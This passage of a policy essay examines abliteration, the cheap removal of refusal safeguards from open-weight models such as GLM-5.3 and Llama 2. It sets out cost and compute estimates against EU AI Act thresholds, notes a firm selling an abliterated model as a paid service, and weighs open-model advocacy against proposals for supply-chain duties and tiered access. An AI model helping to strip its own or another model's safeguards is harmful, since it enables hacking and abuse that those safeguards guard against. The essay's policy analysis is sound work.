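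American law is stricter about sexual deepfakes. The federal Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove sexual images made without consent when a victim asks. But this duty applies to the images, not the tools that make them, and when Transformer investigated in 2025, neither the United States nor Britain had explicitly banned distributing those tools.

### Why the EU's computing threshold misses abliteration

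The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. The strictest apply to providers of models that pose systemic risk, which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Releasing a model's weights openly doesn't exempt its provider from these stricter duties.

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the modifier can't find out how much computing that was, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

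Removing refusals takes far less computing than this. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. If an hour on the chip costs $2.50, the known costs of removing refusals give an upper limit on the number of operations used.

| Alteration | Cost | Computing at most (FLOP) | EU threshold (FLOP) | Fraction of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abliterating a model like Llama 2 70B | $5 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 1/39,000 |
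| Fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat 70B | $200 | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 1/970 |
| Abliterating GLM-5.3 | $4,400 | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1/530 |

The last row assumes that GLM-5.3 counts as a systemic-risk model and that the person modifying it doesn't know how much computing Z.ai used. Even if it counted as an ordinary model, the modification would use less than a fifth of the threshold. Crossing the threshold for DeepSeek-V3 would cost at least $760,000, and in practice a good deal more, because chips never run at full theoretical speed.

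Lowering the Commission's compute threshold wouldn't help, because abliteration takes less computing than most ordinary fine-tuning. A threshold low enough to cover abliteration would also cover a hospital that adapts a model to its own records. A rule aimed at people who publish a model after deliberately removing its safeguards would fit the problem better. It would have to rely on evidence of intent, because fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident.

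Bouchaud and Semenzin report that the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, or that lack reasonable safeguards against it. The ban may be hard to apply to model hubs, because an add-on file becomes a working system only when someone combines it with an image model.

### Duties for hosts or freedom for open models

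Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism argues that duties should extend along a model's supply chain, from the developer to hubs, cloud companies and firms that run models for customers. He thinks the firms that run models are especially well placed to check customers who use altered models at scale. The worst case he described, in July 2026, was a leading model with its safeguards removed, running as a paid service in a permissive country and open to anyone with an account. By the end of August, Abliteration was selling something close to this from Palo Alto.

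Lambert and Xu wrote in June, when they feared that the US government might restrict or ban open models. They argue that open software has helped students learn, let people start companies cheaply and kept monopolies in check, as Linux did with Windows. In their view, open-weight models now keep OpenAI and Anthropic in check, and many American start-ups depend on open-weight models, including Chinese models. They think that if the United States restricted its own open models, much of the world would adopt China's instead.

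Their argument about competition is strong, but their argument about security is weaker. They say open models are safer because more people can inspect them and fix bugs, but nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading three trillion numbers the way a programmer reads code. They also cite engineers' ability to "tune out unwanted model behaviors, like censorship" as an advantage. Hobbyists, who call refusals censorship too, use the same freedom to remove them.

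They concede that open models are worth monitoring when they reach leading capability. GLM-5.3 came out two months later, and Fasano and colleagues judged that its weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking ability available to criminals, so the concession covers more now than it did at the time.

Neither side was answering the other, but Hadley's article contains a reply to the case for openness. He calls open models one of the field's most valuable developments and says he wants them made safer. Most of his proposals would leave developers free to publish, except that he thinks a highly capable model with removable safeguards may call for a controlled release or none. Every open-weight model so far has had removable safeguards, so a government that adopted this as a rule would in effect ban the strongest ones. Lambert and Xu have good reason to worry about that. Their arguments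 are much weaker against identity checks at a company selling an altered GLM-5.3, because students and start-ups could still use the original freely.

A broad restriction on open-weight models could hinder cyber defence, as Hugging Face's own experience shows. During the accidental cyberattack on the company in July 2026, closed models' guardrails obstructed its defence. Staff had to submit large amounts of real attack data for analysis, so they turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, as *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) explains. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes the irony that the United States was considering a ban on open-weight models at the time. The episode is a good argument for letting defenders use open-weight models, but not for uncensored copies.

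Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose tiered access as a middle course. Anyone could download weaker models for learning, researchers and businesses would register for stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable, without receiving the weights. An independent body would assess each model's ability, autonomy, intended field and demonstrated safety, and the highest result would decide its tier. A model could move up a tier if fine-tuning removed its safeguards.

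A tiered rule would account for the difference between a classroom model and GLM-5.3 better than a single rule for all open weights. It would also leave hobbyists free to alter the weaker models, where they can do the least damage. But it can't move GLM-5.3 into the top tier now that people have copies, and it would need China's cooperation to cover the next model like it. Without that cooperation, American restrictions on publishing weights would fall mainly on companies such as Amazon, whose Ergo is weaker than the Chinese models that hobbyists can already download.
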